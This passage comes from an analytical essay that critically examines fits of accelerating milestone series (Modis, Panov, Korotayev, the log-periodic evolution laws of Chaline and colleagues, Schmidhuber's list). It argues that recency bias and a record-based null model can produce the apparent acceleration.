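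Korotayev supports the analogy with a mathematical argument from Alexey Fomin. In the human part of Panov's list, population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 from one milestone to the next. On the population hyperbola, multiplying the population by 2.8 divides the time left until the convergence date by 2.8, so the intervals between milestones must shrink by the same factor, which is close to Panov's ratio of 2.67. If larger populations produce more inventors and bring the next milestone sooner, a bend in the population curve should eventually bend the milestone curve too. Korotayev nevertheless treats the near match in convergence dates, 2027 for both population and Panov's list, as largely a coincidence.

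Bellina and colleagues object to treating the two hyperbolas as one process, because the number of people follows a hyperbola, while for milestones only the rate does. Their models produce the population hyperbola from encounters between pairs and the milestone hyperbola from combinations of any number of existing elements. They also point out that models of this kind include no outside limit, such as scarce resources, and so can't predict when growth will slow, and they consider the singularity date "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration".

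This seems right for the milestone curve, which implies that the pattern must break before 2029 but doesn't show when or how. Korotayev's case for a slowdown rests on other evidence, including population and studies reporting slower economic growth and innovation. Someone who rejected that evidence could accept his fit and still expect decades of acceleration.

### The list that ends in artificial intelligence

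In 2025 Modis repeated the exercise with 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to artificial intelligence in 2023. The AI milestone has no following interval yet, so he fitted the bell-shaped curve to the first 13.

| | All events | Major events only |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness, α | 0.7907 | 0.8119 |
| Midpoint, x₀ | 13.75 | 13.71 |
| R² | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| Next milestone | 2052 | 2050 |
| The one after | 2092 | 2085 |

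In the May 2026 article, Modis uses the second column and suggests that the milestone around 2050 will be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He expects it to add less complexity than AI but more than nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor combined.

An R² of 0.98 is weak support for the bell curve in particular. The values before the Renaissance barely affect the fit, so five intervals determine the curve's three constants. On the major-events list, those intervals are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. Unlike the 2002 article, neither article reports an exponential fit for comparison.

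The fitted peak is also suspiciously close to the end of both lists. In 2002 it was at 27.89 on a list of 28, which Modis converted to 1990. On the new list it is at 13.75 out of 14, or about 2016. The new list ends 28 years later than the old one, and its peak is about 26 years later. Modis thinks this reinforces his earlier conclusion that "we are sitting on top of the world". It could also mean that the fitted peak tends to stay near the end of whatever list he uses.

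In both fits, every measured value lies before the midpoint, so the falling half of the bell curve contains no data. It comes from the symmetry of the formula.

Modis now argues for that symmetry from physics. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, tends to rise along an S-shaped path, and he takes complexity to be its rate of change. His favourite example is cream in coffee, which is easy to describe before stirring and after complete mixing, but hard to describe in between. Modis concedes that the relation between entropy and complexity doesn't hold rigorously in every case. Another difficulty is that the coffee cup is a closed system, while Modis himself described the evolving world as an open one in 2024. Even if one accepts the analogy, it implies only that complexity peaks, and the date of the peak still has to come from the milestones.

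Modis has also changed the labels on the chart. In 2002 the height of the bell curve was the *growth* of complexity, so complexity would keep rising after the peak, but more slowly. Since 2024 he has called the height complexity and the accumulated total something close to entropy, so the same kind of curve now means that complexity will fall. The new labels don't affect the dates of future milestones, because both versions predict longer intervals.

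### One equation behind the three curves

LePoire's *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* proposes a compromise between the hyperbola and the logistic. It divides history into three phases, life, humans and civilisation, which began about 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago. Each phase contains about six smaller transitions, each about three times as fast as the last. If the factor is √10, or about 3.16, six transitions give exactly the factor of 1,000 that separates the phases. The listed dates cannot test this pattern because they are rounded to 5 billion, 1.5 billion, 500 million, 150 million and so on, which builds in the factor of three. Modis had also seen seven smaller S-curves in his 2002 data, but he drew them by eye because each had too few points to fit.

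LePoire's equation for the whole process is more useful here:

y′ = k[y(1 − y)]²

Here y is the fraction of the process completed, y′ is its rate of change per year and k is a constant. While y is small, 1 − y is nearly 1 and the equation reduces to y′ = ky², whose solution is a hyperbola with an infinite rate of change at the convergence date. As y grows, the factor 1 − y shrinks and keeps the rate finite.

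Modis's bell leads to the same equation. Let y be the fraction of his S-curve already completed. Because the curve is logistic, y increases at each milestone by an amount proportional to y(1 − y). The height of the bell, which by Modis's definition gives the number of milestones per year, is also proportional to y(1 − y). The increase in y per year is the product of these two quantities, so it is proportional to [y(1 − y)]².

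The three curves differ by a single factor, 1 − y, which slows growth in Modis's logistic. Without it, the logistic becomes his exponential, which in calendar time is Korotayev's hyperbola. LePoire observes that one can read Modis's data either as the first half of a logistic or as a sequence approaching a singularity.

### What the dates can decide

This table compares the curves interval by interval, using the published equations and the canonical dates from 2003. All intervals are in years. Modis fitted averages over his sources, so the listed intervals are close to his data points but not identical.

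| Interval after | On the list | Exponential (Modis) | Hyperbolic (Korotayev) | Logistic (Modis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 2,660 | 2,400 | 1,960 |
| Buddha, democracy | 997 | 1,250 | 1,200 | 910 |
| Zero, decimals | 901 | 590 | 715 | 430 |
| Renaissance | 314 | 276 | 277 | 210 |
| Steam engine | 125 | 130 | 124 | 108 |
| Modern physics | 50 | 61 | 63 | 62 |
| DNA, transistor | 45 | 29 | 38 | 42 |
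| Internet, human genome | not yet known | 13 | 17 | 38 |

The logistic fit does best on the last completed interval and worst on four of the other six. Over the whole period, all three curves are accurate to within about a factor of two, and the errors of any one curve are often larger than the differences between the curves.

The logistic is hard to tell apart from the hyperbola because its brake is weak until close to the midpoint. With Modis's 2002 steepness, the brake lowers the rate by only 9% three milestones before the midpoint, 18% two before and 32% one before. The interval after zero and decimals was 26% longer than the hyperbola gives and more than twice as long as the logistic gives. Scatter of that size hides a reduction of 9% or 18%. The brake is detectable only in the last interval or two, which depend most on how the compiler groups twentieth-century inventions.

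The curves diverge only in the bottom row, where they put the next milestone 13, 17 or 38 years after 1995. Modis's later choice of 2023 for AI makes the interval 28 years, between the hyperbolic and logistic values. Another milestone could show whether the acceleration is continuing, if people agreed on what counted as one, but it would be less useful for testing the bell curve. If the rate simply stopped rising and milestones kept arriving every 28 years, the next would fall in 2051, between Modis's two forecasts, and the one after that in 2079, compared with 2085 or 2092 on his curves.

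## Log-periodic laws of evolution and history

Modis and Panov each followed a single line of history up to the present. In 1999 three French researchers, the palaeontologist Jean Chaline, the astrophysicist Laurent Nottale and the economist Pierre Grou, fitted the same kind of geometric series to separate branches of life and found that each branch had its own convergence date. Their paper, *L'arbre de la vie a-t-il une structure fractale ?*, covered life as a whole, sauropod dinosaurs, rodents, horses and primates. Their claim matters here because one of the series stops 157 million years ago, so nobody's memory of recent events can have shaped it.

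### The formula and where it comes from

The formula is:

T_n = T_c + (T_0 − T_c) g^(−n)

This is Panov's series in different notation. T_n is the date of event n, T_0 is the date of event zero, g is the scale ratio, and T_c is the convergence date, which the three call the critical date. The formula can also describe what they call a deceleration, in which T_c comes before the first event and the intervals grow by the factor g.

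Chaline and colleagues derive the formula from the shape of a tree. If a branch of radius r splits into k equal smaller ones and the total cross-section stays the same, as it would if the branches carried a constant flow of sap, each smaller branch has a radius of r/√k. More generally, the radius shrinks by a factor of k^(1/D), where D is a dimension that equals 2 for a cross-section. If the branches get shorter in the same ratio as they get thinner, g = k^(1/D). Chaline and colleagues replace the length of a branch with the time between two evolutionary events. Three branches at each fork and D = 2 would give g = √3, or about 1.73. This is an analogy, which they call the simplest possible hypothesis, and it gives no biological reason for the timing.

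The physics behind the analogy is *discrete scale invariance*, the property of looking the same only when magnified by certain factors. The standard example is the Cantor set, which is made by deleting the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Either end of the set looks exactly like the whole when magnified three times, but not when magnified 1.5 times. *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions* traces the idea to work on shock waves and turbulence in the 1960s. If an eddy usually breaks into two or three smaller eddies, but never ten or twenty, the flow has a preferred ratio between sizes.

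In the 1990s Didier Sornette and others looked for such ratios in the build-up to earthquakes and stock market crashes. They had continuous measurements, so they could look for an oscillation that speeds up towards the critical date. Chaline and colleagues had only a short list of dates for each lineage and had to decide which events to count as successive steps in the pattern.

### How they tested the fit

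For each possible T_c, they plotted log(T_c − T_n) against the rank n, as Panov does, and calculated g from the slope. They used Student's t, which rises as the correlation gets closer to perfect, to measure how closely the points fit a straight line, and chose the T_c with the highest t.

Because sorted dates always correlate strongly with their ranks, the three also generated random dates, sorted them, and ran the same search for the best T_c. They report how often the random dates fit as well as the real ones, expressed as a probability. Cash and colleagues later published thresholds for t. With seven events, random dates reach a t of 27 one time in a hundred and 46 one time in a thousand. With five events, the thresholds are 34 and 100.

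| Lineage | Events | Critical date | g | t | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, from first cells to primates | 8 | 15 million years ago | 1.81 | 52 | below 1 in 1,000 |
| Sauropods | 5 | 139 million years ago | 1.5 | 70 | below 2 in 1,000 |
| Rodents | 7 | 12 million years ahead | 1.28 | 46 | below 1 in 1,000 |
| North American horses | 9 | 0.4 million years ahead | 1.30 | 40 | below 1 in 1,000 |
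| Primates | 7 | 2.25 million years ahead | 1.74 | 71 | 2 in 10,000 |

The date for life as a whole is very uncertain, ranging from 35 million years ago to 25 million years in the future. *Fractal structure of evolutionary trees* (2002), a page on Nottale's website, adds theropod dinosaurs and echinoderms, the group that includes starfish and sea urchins. Echinoderms are the only one of the page's seven lineages that decelerates.

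Calibrating t against random dates improved on quoting R², but neither paper explains how the random dates were distributed. If they were spread evenly over the period, a low probability rules out a history with no acceleration, but not one in which events crowd towards one end for some other reason. As described, the simulations also don't account for the search that produced the list.

Dating errors are another problem. For a second set of sauropod dates, 230, 208, 182, 167 and 156 million years ago, the paper reports a t of 101, but the printed dates give about 29, which is below even the one-in-a-hundred threshold. The 208 is probably a misprint, because changing it to 203 raises t to about 155. The fit can therefore go from unremarkable to extremely strong when a single date shifts by five million years, which is well within the uncertainty of such dates.

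### How many choices the fit allows

Chaline and colleagues describe T_c and g as the formula's only two parameters, but their regression also adjusts T_0 because it doesn't force the line through the first event. For the sauropods, it therefore fits three parameters to only five dates.

The choice of events gives much more freedom. When the three used every date for the appearance of dinosaur families in a standard guide, they found no acceleration. They objected that the guide mixed major and minor branchings, and instead took five branchings from a published family tree of the sauropods. For rodents they used peaks in the number of new species, and the critical date again depended on the reading of the data. Seven peaks put it 12 million years in the future, while a slightly different reading with eight peaks put it 35 million years in the future.

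Next, each event needs a rank. The horse data list 14 genera, starting with *Hyracotherium* 54 million years ago. The next two appeared 50 and 47 million years ago, and no other new genus appeared until 38 million years ago. Those intervals don't shrink, so the paper counts the first three genera as one event, on the grounds that their dates overlap within their errors and the change was gradual. Two other pairs of genera share a date, and each pair also counts as one event.

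At the recent end, the gap between *Plesippus* (6 million years ago) and *Equus* (2 million) is too long for the series. The paper leaves three ranks empty between them and predicts that fossils will be found for missing events at 4.6, 3.5 and 2.6 million years ago. With the empty ranks, the ten dates give a t of 60 and a critical date 0.3 million years in the future. If *Equus* takes the next rank instead, the best t falls to about 30, the one-in-a-hundred threshold for ten events, and the critical date moves to between 9 and 10 million years in the future. One argument for the empty ranks is that the nine older dates alone give a critical date near the present, although with an error of 4 million years.

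The law also allows events to either speed up or slow down. Cash and colleagues report that rodent evolution decelerated in its first phase and accelerated in the later one. A list of dates can therefore support the law whether the intervals between them grow or shrink.

The critical date also means different things for different lineages. *Equus* died out in North America about 10,000 years ago, close to the fitted date, and the paper presents this as a successful retrodiction. Sauropods survived their critical date by more than 70 million years, so the paper interprets that date as the end of the group's capacity to evolve. Extinction near the critical date and survival long past it can't both be strong evidence for the same law.

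### The primates and the authors' replies

The primate series has the strongest claim to predictive power. It runs from the first primate, 65 million years ago, through events 40, 20, 10, 5 and 2 million years ago, to *Homo sapiens* 180,000 years ago. Chaline and colleagues say that the first four dates predict the last three "very precisely". The next event of the same size would come in about 800,000 years.

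Their supporting table uses a ratio of 1.73 throughout, calculated from the whole series, including the dates to be predicted. Fitting only the first four dates by the same method gives a ratio of about 1.6 and a critical date about 9 million years in the future. The next three events would fall roughly 3 million years ago, 1.5 million years from now and 4 million years from now. The actual dates are 5 million, 2 million and 180,000 years ago.

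The authors did consider whether the law was an illusion of perspective, since older fossils are scarcer and their dates less certain. They gave four reasons for rejecting this:

- For such a bias to explain the pattern, the dates would need errors of about 35%, not the usual 10%.
- Real events cluster around the calculated dates, whereas a bias would produce only an average trend.
- A bias would make every series converge on the present, and most don't.
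- The sauropod series ends far in the past.

The first reason addresses errors in dating but not the selection of events. A compiler who picked roughly one event each time the age halved would get a very similar series even with perfectly accurate dates.

The clustering is the most impressive of the four. The paper compares a combined list, from the Big Bang to *Homo sapiens*, with a grid of dates calculated from T_c = 2.3 million years in the future and g = 1.73. It puts the probability of such close agreement below one in a billion. But T_c and g both came from the primate series, which was also included in the test, so some of the agreement was guaranteed.

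The third reason concerns where each list stops and what it leaves out. The primate list of Chaline and colleagues has no human species between the first *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*. Adding *Homo heidelbergensis*, at about 600,000 years ago, moves the best critical date from 2.25 million to about 0.6 million years in the future, although they say the date is stable whichever events they include. The new fit has a t of about 44, which still passes the one-in-a-thousand threshold for eight events, so both dates count as highly significant.

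The sauropods rule out a bias towards the present for that lineage. This is the three authors' best reply, but it rests on five dates and a very sensitive t. The palaeontologist Eric Buffetaut published a commentary on the paper, and they answered it in the same journal later in 1999.

They limit the law to the timing of events, not their nature, and see it as a statistical framework within which chance still operates.

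### Embryos, jazz and empires

Cash and colleagues, including all three original authors, extended the formula to human development. Their 17 stages run from the first cell division, 30 hours after conception, to adulthood at 18 to 22 years. Successive intervals lengthen by a factor of 1.71, and the fitted starting point is within about two hours of conception. They continued the series to stages at 30 to 35 years, 52 to 57 years and just under 100.

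The two hours are less remarkable than they sound, because the first stages are 1.25, 3 and 4 to 5 days after conception, so even a one-day error in the starting point would visibly bend the line. Any list of stages spaced roughly evenly in the logarithm of age would give a starting point near conception, whatever the reason for the spacing. A fit using only the stages from birth onwards put the starting point 130 days before conception, with an error of 150 days.

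Ivan Brissaud, a retired physicist, applied the formula to jazz in *La chronologie du jazz suit-elle une loi log-périodique ?* (2007). He found that styles followed one another faster and faster until the 1950s and then more slowly, with a ratio of 1.34. The accelerating half converges on 1968 and the decelerating half starts from 1932. Brissaud argues that neither date has any real meaning and adopts 1952, which he calls their average (the average is actually 1950). He links this date to a creative crisis in the era of cool jazz. But in the formula, T_c is the date on which an accelerating series converges or from which a decelerating one starts. Because the two halves have values of T_c 36 years apart, they don't share a critical date, and averaging the values doesn't give them one.

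Brissaud then turned to territorial expansion with Chaline, Grou and Nottale. In *Expansions territoriales log-périodiques* (2012), they added up the land that Russia and Rome each acquired over time, split each curve into S-shaped waves, and fitted the log-periodic formula to the midpoints of the waves.

| | Midpoints of the waves | Published T_c | Published g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1472, 1607, 1858 | 1290 | 1.71 |
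| Rome | 272, 195 and 85 BC | 490 BC | 1.30 |

The authors link the Russian critical date to the rise of Moscow under Prince Daniel and the Roman one to the founding of the Republic, traditionally dated to 509 BC. But the formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through any three dates with unequal intervals, and a perfect fit to three waves is no evidence for the law. Solving it exactly for the dates in the table gives a ratio of 1.86 and a start in 1315 for Russia, and a ratio of 1.43 and a start in 452 BC for Rome.

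For Russia they made a further check. The formula gave earlier waves in 1354 and 1400, and the data from 1300 to 1500 showed one centred on 1388. That wave took 139 years to rise, however, so a match to within 12 years is weak evidence. They concede that the number of Roman waves is extremely small. Brissaud had argued in 2007 that many more studies of this kind would settle the matter, but more studies would help only if they included the failures.

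A second argument in these papers is that the same ratios keep appearing. By 2012 the preferred values were 1.316, 1.732 and 2.280, the first three powers of the fourth root of 3. Road-building under the Roman Republic gave a ratio of 2.20, with an error of 0.40, which Brissaud and colleagues count as agreement with 2.280. With an error that large, any ratio from 1 to 2.6 would have agreed with at least one of the three values. The jazz ratio of 1.34, with an error of 0.11, agrees with 1.316, but in 2007 Brissaud had matched it to the square root of 2 and inferred that each style of jazz splits into two branches.

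### Faixat's rival rhythm

José Díez Faixat, a Spanish architect, arrived in 1981 at a hypothesis that fits many of the same events with a different rule. *Beyond Darwin* compares evolution to the harmonics of a musical instrument. In his scheme, evolution moves in cycles, each a third as long as the one before, and new forms appear at two "nodes" in each cycle. He fixed the scale with the Big Bang and the beginnings of life on Earth. The cycles converge around 2217, in what he calls "a moment of infinite creativity".

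In an addendum, Díez Faixat answers readers who suspected he had forced the fit. He matches Chaline and colleagues' events to his nodes one by one and finds almost complete agreement. He also notes that their ratio of √3, applied twice, gives his ratio of 3.

The two rules still differ. In his dates for the nodes, the age alternately halves and drops by a third, from 1,000 million years to 500, 330 and 165. In the other formula, the steps are nearly equal at first. The table shows some of the events included in both schemes, with dates in millions of years ago.

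| Event | Date used by Chaline and colleagues | Their formula, with g = √3 | Faixat's node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with a nucleus | 1,750 | 1,780 | 1,500 |
| Four-limbed animals | 380 | 340 | 330 |
| Warm-blooded animals | 220 | 200 | 165 |
| First primates | 65 | 63.5 | 54 |
| *Proconsul*, an early ape | 20 | 19.6 | 18 |
| Common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas | 10 | 10.4 | 12 |
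| First *Homo* | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

For the 13 events up to the first *Homo*, the formula is off by about 6% on average and Faixat's nodes by about 14%. He accounts for the difference by placing many events in the "period leading up to" a node. The appearance of *Australopithecus* may belong to either of two nodes.

The schemes differ near the present. In the formula, *Homo sapiens* is the next event after the first *Homo*, while Faixat's scheme has four nodes in between, which he assigns to other human species. The formula leaves 2.3 million years until the end, and Faixat's scheme leaves about two centuries. Two rules can thus match the same dozen old events, in their authors' judgment, and still disagree about the end by a factor of roughly 10,000.

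### Log-periodicity from noise

Physicists working on earthquakes found that their own methods could create a log-periodic pattern. *Artifactual log-periodicity in finite size data* (Huang, Johansen and colleagues, 1999) examined aftershocks, whose rate falls roughly as one divided by the time since the main earthquake. Sornette, one of the paper's five authors, had done much to introduce log-periodicity into the field.

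They simulated aftershocks that followed this rule and were otherwise random, so the data contained no preferred ratio. Each of 1,000 runs had 100 events between times 0.1 and 100. For each run they took these steps:

1. They counted the events up to each moment, which gave a rising cumulative curve.
2. They fitted a smooth power law and subtracted it.
3. They searched what was left for regular oscillations in the logarithm of time.

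By the usual formula, 99.4% of the runs contained an oscillation significant at better than the 99% level, but all of these oscillations were artefacts.

The logarithmic time axis and the cumulative count together produce these oscillations. Events whose rate falls as one over time are spread evenly, on average, along a logarithmic time axis, so random clusters and gaps on that axis look like log-periodic structure. In a cumulative count, a chance cluster raises the curve at every later point, so short oscillations fade and long ones remain. Because the length of the record limits how long an oscillation can be, the strongest one tends to have about one and a half cycles across the whole record, whatever the subject. Its amplitude falls as the inverse square root of the number of events.

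Huang and colleagues then analysed 27 real aftershock sequences from southern California. Most showed clear log-periodic oscillations, but these were not significantly different from the ones in simulated sequences of the same size. The strongest oscillations followed an earthquake near Santa Barbara Island, and four of the first ten simulations of that sequence produced stronger ones. A second method, which measured the aftershock rate in a moving window with a fixed number of events, also created false oscillations. Noise didn't fully explain some faint remaining structure, and they thought settling the question would take about ten times as many events. They called for a reassessment of earlier reports of log-periodicity in earthquakes and the rupture of materials, including several of their own. One of these, on chemical changes in groundwater before the 1995 Kobe earthquake, had already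 held up in a comparison with synthetic data.

They didn't examine evolutionary lists, but those lists have both ingredients. An event's rank is a cumulative count, and Chaline and colleagues accept that the fossil record may spread their events evenly in the logarithm of age. The random dates in that study corrected for the sorting. A stricter test would draw the random dates evenly in the logarithm of age and count how often they also produce a high t and a critical date away from the present.

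### Forecasting crashes

Financial markets provide much more data and many more chances for a prediction to fail. In the log-periodic power law model, the price of an asset in a bubble accelerates towards a critical time t_c, with an oscillation that depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, t_c − t. Fitting this curve to past prices gives an estimate of t_c, when a crash is most likely.

Later tests have been discouraging. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010) reports a study by Bothmer and Meister, who applied the model's conditions to three-year stretches of the Dow Jones index between 1912 and 2000. A crash followed within a year in 229 cases, but the conditions signalled only 65 of them. In *On the nature of the stock market*, the model was refitted each day to forecast the next crash. More forecasts than usual pointed to early April, shortly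 before a real fall on the 14th, but there were too many false alarms overall, and the author found only a limited advantage in prediction.

The model still has many users. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) calls it the dominant theoretical framework for bubbles. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) reports log-periodic oscillations in two bubbles on the Tehran stock exchange and compares them with 100 artificial series for each of several kinds of noise. This is a suitable check, and after it autocorrelation and extreme price moves remained plausible explanations for the oscillations in the weaker bubble. Both bubbles were already over, so the result provides little evidence about forecasting.

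*When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) tested the method on simulated networks, where the true process is known. The method gave early and accurate warnings when the failures really had a preferred ratio, but it could also reach a high R² on data without one, which the paper identifies as the main practical danger. As a safeguard, the paper proposes counting how many full oscillations the data resolve before trusting the predicted date. In the aftershock simulations, noise alone usually produced one or two oscillations, and about one run in ten reached two and a half.

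## Why listed events crowd towards the present

Anyone who compiles a list of 20 or 30 milestones has to leave out nearly everything that has happened. If compilers leave out a larger share of old events than of recent ones, the events they keep will crowd towards their own time, even if events occurred at a steady rate.

If compilers keep a share of events that is inversely proportional to age, the result is a geometric series. Suppose that events happen at a constant rate, and that a compiler keeps 2% of those from 100 to 200 years ago, 1% from 200 to 400 years ago and 0.5% from 400 to 800 years ago. Each period is twice as long as the one after it, but the compiler keeps half the share, so all three contribute the same number of milestones. If the pattern continues towards the present, the periods keep halving in length, and the series converges on the day the compiler writes the list.

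Milestone lists are undisputedly tiny samples of the past, but the argument holds only if their compilers also favour recent events by roughly this amount.

### Schmidhuber's list

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had compiled such a list, gave one of the clearest statements of the problem. He published his list in 2006 and restated it in *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), a survey of artificial intelligence. He counts back from a convergence date of 2040 in 80-year lifetimes and finds a turning point at each power of two.

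| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Some of the events |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing, Sumer and Egypt |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy and science |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China, Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, Reformation |
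| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | Computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

The 2007 version adds steps at 2020 and 2030, which were then still in the future.

Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10%. On a logarithmic scale, bands of 10% on either side of the steps cover 29% of the scale, so a date picked at random has a 29% chance of fitting. With four candidate events per step, the chance that at least one fits is about 75%, and several entries name more than four. Some of the named events still fall outside the bands. The step at 1400 includes the Mongol Empire, which reached its greatest extent around 1279, and the Reformation, which began in 1517. These dates are off by 19% and 18%, counting back from 2040.

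In 2014 Schmidhuber found a second pattern, which runs from the Big Bang to the same date, 2040, but divides the remaining time by four at each step. He had also tried dividing by three and by five, without success. Agriculture appears in both patterns, 10,240 years before 2040 in the first and about 13,000 in the second, a difference of more than 25%.

Schmidhuber himself warned readers about the first list. He would be 77 in 2040, admitted he was very interested in witnessing the convergence, and thought this might lead him to notice patterns that suited him. He also imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on European printing (around 1444), the discovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. The interval had halved, so the historian could have predicted that history would converge around 1540.

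His tentative explanation is that people's memories and history books give equal space to stretches of the past that grow exponentially longer the further back they go. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. If a book gives each stretch one chapter with one headline event, the scale ratio of those events is about 2. With two headline events per chapter it would be √2, so the ratio depends on how much room the book has.

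Schmidhuber also mentions a second, supposedly similar rule, under which everything older than n units of time gets 1/n units of memory. Taken literally, this rule is much steeper, because each doubling of age would get half the space of the one before, and a list would soon run out of old events. Schmidhuber (2012) leaves open whether memory explains the pattern.

### The logarithmic ruler

The January 2006 blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* derives the same pattern without any theory of memory. It assumes only that a list-maker wants to cover a very long period and to include some recent events so that the list seems relevant to readers.

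These two aims are hard to combine on a linear timeline. If a line one metre long represented 10 billion years, the 5,000 years since the invention of writing would take up 0.0005 millimetres. The usual solution is a logarithmic scale, with evenly spaced marks for 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago and so on. If a list-maker then spreads events evenly along the scale, the ratio between successive ages is constant. For example, if each event is twice as old as the next, the interval between them is half the older event's age. The interval to the next event is therefore always proportional to the time before the present. Kurzweil's charts show this relationship.

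Three events per power of ten would give a ratio of 2.15 between successive events, close to the 2.13 in Modis's exponential fit. The agreement follows from arithmetic, since Modis's list has 27 milestones spread over about nine powers of ten. The ratio is ordinary, because any list with about three events per power of ten will have roughly the same one.

According to the post, someone living in 1600 would have listed as many momentous events from the previous century as people now list for the twentieth. A modern compiler reduces the sixteenth century to "the Reformation" but lists radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the Internet separately.

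The post tests this by plotting Modis's intervals against their ages and fitting a straight line, which has an R² of 0.7. This is weak support, because on linear axes a few intervals of a billion years or more largely determine the R². The argument works better as a demonstration that list-making alone could create the pattern.

### How strongly people favour the recent past

Psychologists who study collective memory have measured this preference by asking people to name the most important events and figures in world history. Liu et al. (2009) describe a "huge recency effect" in an earlier study of six Asian and six Western samples, where more than two-thirds of the nominations came from the past 100 years. When they repeated the exercise with students in 12 other countries, including China, India, Russia and Brazil, the past century accounted for 72% of the events and 78% of the figures.

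This preference for recent events is stronger than Schmidhuber's first rule implies. If people gave equal space to each doubling of age, from one year ago to 5,000 years ago, the past century would get 54%. His second rule would give it 99%, so the students' figure falls between the two. But the percentages count nominations, and a great many students named the Second World War, which a compiler would list only once.

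Written history comes closer to the first rule. *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues, 2017) draws on about 17 million mentions of years between 1000 and 2016. The mentions came from articles in 30 languages, both those on the histories of 193 countries and those they linked to. Across the language editions, 60% to 80% of the mentions were of years after 1800, and very few were of years before 1500. An even spread would have put 21% of them after 1800, while equal space for each doubling of age would have put 71% to 78% there, depending on whether the count starts five years or one year before 2016.

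Samoilenko and colleagues attribute the skew partly to the youth of many of the countries they studied and partly to a more general recency bias. The timelines also peak at the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars, so they fit a smooth rule only approximately.

Scholars who rank achievements statistically try to guard against this bias. In *Human Accomplishment*, the political scientist Charles Murray counted a person as significant if at least half of the qualified reference works in a field mentioned them, and ended the survey in 1950. According to a review by the blogger nomagicpill, Murray chose that date to avoid the worst of "epochcentric bias". This is the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's term for the extra recognition that recent work receives. The reviewer considered balancing the sources by age instead, but a book from 1930 can't cover the following 20 years.

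Murray's cutoff would remove the Internet from Modis's list and leave the milestone for DNA and the transistor, dated to 1950, right at the cutoff. People who fit curves to milestones instead rely most heavily on the latest few intervals.

### The record model

None of this explains why attention to the past should fall off as one divided by age. One way to get that result is a *null model*, which describes how the data would look if the claimed law did not exist. The *record model* makes three assumptions:

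1. Events happen at a constant rate.
2. Each event has a random importance, and the odds are the same at every date.
3. A compiler lists an event only if it outranks everything that has happened since.

The third assumption is less odd than it looks, because it amounts to listing the most important event of the past ten years, the past hundred years, the past thousand years and every length of time in between. An old event stays on the list until something more important happens.

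Here is an example with one event per century and importance on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Centuries ago | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Listed? | yes | | | | yes | | | yes | | yes |

The listed events are 1,000, 600, 300 and 100 years old, so the intervals between them are 400, 300 and 200 years. These intervals shrink towards the present, although the full set of events occurred at a constant rate. The event of 800 years ago is more important than two of the listed ones, but it is left off the list because a more important event followed it.

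Now suppose that another century passes and brings an event of importance 8. The compiler adds it and drops the events of importance 7 and 3, which no longer outrank every later event. The remaining events are 1,100, 700 and 100 years old, so the intervals between them, 400 and 600 years, no longer shrink. Under the model, lists crowd towards the present on average, but a list this short can easily depart from that pattern.

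### Working out the probabilities

Mathematicians have studied records, such as the highest temperature so far, for more than 50 years. Their results apply here with age, measured back from the present, in place of time.

If we number the events from the most recent to the oldest, the k-th event makes the list when it is the most important of the k events from then until now. Each of those k events is equally likely to be the most important, so the probability is 1/k. As *A record-driven growth process* (2008) points out, the distribution of importance doesn't matter, because whether a value is a record depends only on which values are larger. Whether one event makes the list is also independent of whether any other does.

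The expected length of the list is the sum of the probabilities. For n events, this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which *Extremes and Records* (2019) approximates as ln n + 0.577. In the ten-event example, the exact sum is 2.93, and the list happened to have four entries.

Between the m-th and the n-th event, the expected number is about ln n − ln m, or ln(n/m). At a constant rate, an event's number is proportional to its age. The expected number of milestones between ages a and b is therefore:

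ln(b/a)

The rate of events cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether a candidate event happens every day or every year, as long as several have happened since age a. Each doubling of age contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, milestones, however far back it lies. The ranking rule alone therefore produces the pattern Schmidhuber describes, in which exponentially longer stretches of time get equal space.

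Krug explains the result behind this spacing with a similar symmetry argument in *Records in a changing world*. The milestone that follows any given one is about equally likely to have any age between zero and the given milestone's age. Half the time it is less than half as old, so the median ratio between successive ages is 2. One ratio in four is above 4, and one in ten is above 10. The geometric mean is e, or about 2.72. Published scale ratios for the Modis and Panov lists run from about 1.95 to 2.67.

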